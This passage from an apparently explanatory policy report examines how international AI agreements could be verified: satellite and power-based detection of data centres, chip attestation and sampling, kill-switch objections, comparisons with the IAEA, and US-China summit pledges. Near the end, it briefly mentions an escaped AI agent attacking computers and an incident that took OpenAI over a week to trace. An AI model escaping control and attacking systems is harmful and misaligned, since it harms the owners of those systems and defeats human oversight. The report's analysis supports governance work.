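Electricity records have a similar limit and require the utility's cooperation. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres drew more than 10 MW in 2023, few enough for inspectors to check one by one, but paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power on that scale. A site using 0.1 MW would be one among millions of ordinary commercial customers, which creates the same base-rate problem that transcript reviewers face.

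The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Proving what a chip has run

All these methods leave open whether known chips are training a forbidden model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme from which much of the later work on attestation descends. It has three parts:

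1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can assemble a large cluster outside the system.

An inspector takes some chips, retrieves their snapshots and asks the developer to account for them. The inspector can rerun part of the declared training to check that it produces the same weights. If the developer has no record that explains a snapshot, the inspector has found an undeclared run.

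Inspectors would not have to examine many chips. If they choose n chips at random and a share s of all chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance of including at least one of those is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A run on 100,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips would use about 0.5% of them, so a random sample of just 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the run. This assumes that the inspector can reach any registered chip, that the snapshots are genuine, and that the registry is complete, because a chip missing from it can't be sampled.

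More recent proposals are meant to produce this evidence without showing inspectors the model. The H100 already includes a trusted execution environment, which can prove what code is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that a developer could in principle use it to prove facts about a training run while keeping the model's design, weights and data secret. The paper also cites an assessment that detailed checks of this sort were "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although the technology was getting closer to allowing them.

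China and the United States would also have little reason to believe reports from each other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to establish from this record what the cluster computed and whether it complied with the agreement. The proposal does not address undeclared chips.

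### Objections to monitoring hardware

The data that would convince an inspector may also be what a developer or army most wants to protect. A weight snapshot, for example, contains part of a model that may have cost billions to train. Shavit designed the scheme to keep models and data confidential, but a government would still have to let foreign inspectors near computers that might be doing military work. Until attestation improves, negotiators will have to either accept inspections that expose sensitive information or rely on declarations that prove very little.

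Another worry is that an authority able to monitor a chip could also control it. Four of the eight proposals include "kill switches" for disabling chips. Nvidia objected to these in August 2025, saying that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could turn off. But the security risk is real, since a thief with the right key could shut down hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories.

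This is a good reason to separate reporting from disabling. A location check can work without the ability to turn anything off. If an agreement gathered chips in monitored buildings, inspectors could enforce a shutdown, the widest form of intervention, by cutting the power on site. They would need a right of entry that the host country could not easily withdraw.

The decline in the computing needed for training is probably the most serious long-term problem. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would need only 10²⁵ in just over four years' time. A cluster of 1,000 chips could perform that many in ten months. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over several sites with slow connections between them, so a cluster need not be in one large building. Lowering the limit would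 keep dangerous runs inside the rules, but it would also bring in many more businesses and sites too small for satellites to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the first task to fail as the limit falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones are less affected.

Limits on training also do not cover the computing used to run models. A developer could stay below the limit and then run a million copies of a capable agent. Training and use are also hard to separate, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use from outside. And chip inspectors cannot recall a model whose weights are already public.

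One proposal is to slow the connections between chips. Conventional training needs chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while a trained model can answer questions using only a few chips. Slow connections would therefore prevent most large-scale training but still let people use trained models. Training methods that need less communication would make this measure less effective.

### An atomic energy agency for AI?

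OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most powerful AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets out one such regime in treaty language. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and have an international technical body supervise chips. Owners would have to turn off any chips that the body could not confirm were following the rules, and inspectors or approved devices would keep checking that those chips stayed off.

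This default makes the proposal much stricter than most inspection regimes, because uncertainty counts against the owner. It also makes governments harder to persuade. Given the current state of attestation, a cautious inspector might have to shut down a lot of harmless work.

The comparison with nuclear inspection works best for materials. The IAEA keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium, compares them with what its inspectors find, and uses seals and cameras between visits. Chips come from few suppliers, and inspectors could count them in much the same way. The IAEA's history also supports Koopmanschap and Barten's main warning. In the 1980s it regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them collect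 environmental samples.

Those samples are one reason the comparison fails. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but a cluster that trained a forbidden model and then wiped its memory may look like any other cluster. Physics also roughly fixes the amount of material needed for a bomb (the IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as its benchmark), whereas the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Trained models, unlike plutonium, can also be copied onto a hard drive.

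Inspectors of AI would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month. The 100,000-chip cluster could perform 10²⁵ operations in three days, so monthly visits would be too slow to enforce the stricter limits, and inspectors would need equipment that monitors sites continuously.

An AI agreement would also need a different political bargain from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept far fewer checks. Two of those five, the United States and China, are also the leading AI powers, so an AI agreement would have to bind the strongest countries first. Arms-control treaties such as START, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's forces, are a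 better model for doing that. Even the IAEA depends on consent. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

### What governments have agreed

No international body has the power to inspect chips or data centres for AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises research on non-military AI for governments each year, but it has no right to demand data from a company or enter a building. The Assembly also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject without negotiating binding rules.

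National testing institutes formed a network in 2024. Its ten founding members include the United States, the UK, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The members compare methods and run joint tests. This work could help a future inspectorate agree on how to measure a model, but the network does not check whether governments keep their promises to each other.

The United States and China have discussed AI at two recent summits. In Washington on 24 September, Xi Jinping called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The table separates what the two governments announced officially from what individuals said.

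| Summit | Reported agreement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November | White House announcement |
| September, Washington | A channel for AI incidents | White House announcement |
| November, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November, Shenzhen | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's official account |
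| November, Shenzhen | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

The September announcements are the most concrete. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the deadline for the dialogue, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes both the dialogue and the channel. The channel could be useful if an escaped agent attacked computers in the other country, because the developer's government could quickly explain that the attack was not deliberate. But somebody would first have to notice and trace the attack, which took OpenAI more than a week in July.

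The November claims are weaker. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the military agreement in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen summit. This is one official's account of the talks, not a written commitment. Human involvement could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan months in advance. Without an agreed text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

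The United States is tightening its controls on chips without China's agreement. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing had already denounced the three export bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The same location checks could one day help to verify a treaty, but China now sees them used to deny it chips, which gives it a reason to build its own chips without them.

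The two governments could begin by exchanging lists of all their data centres above 10 MW. Each side could verify the other's list by satellite, without sending inspectors or having access to any models. The lists would not show what the chips were being used for, but a government would struggle to explain why it had left out a large data centre.
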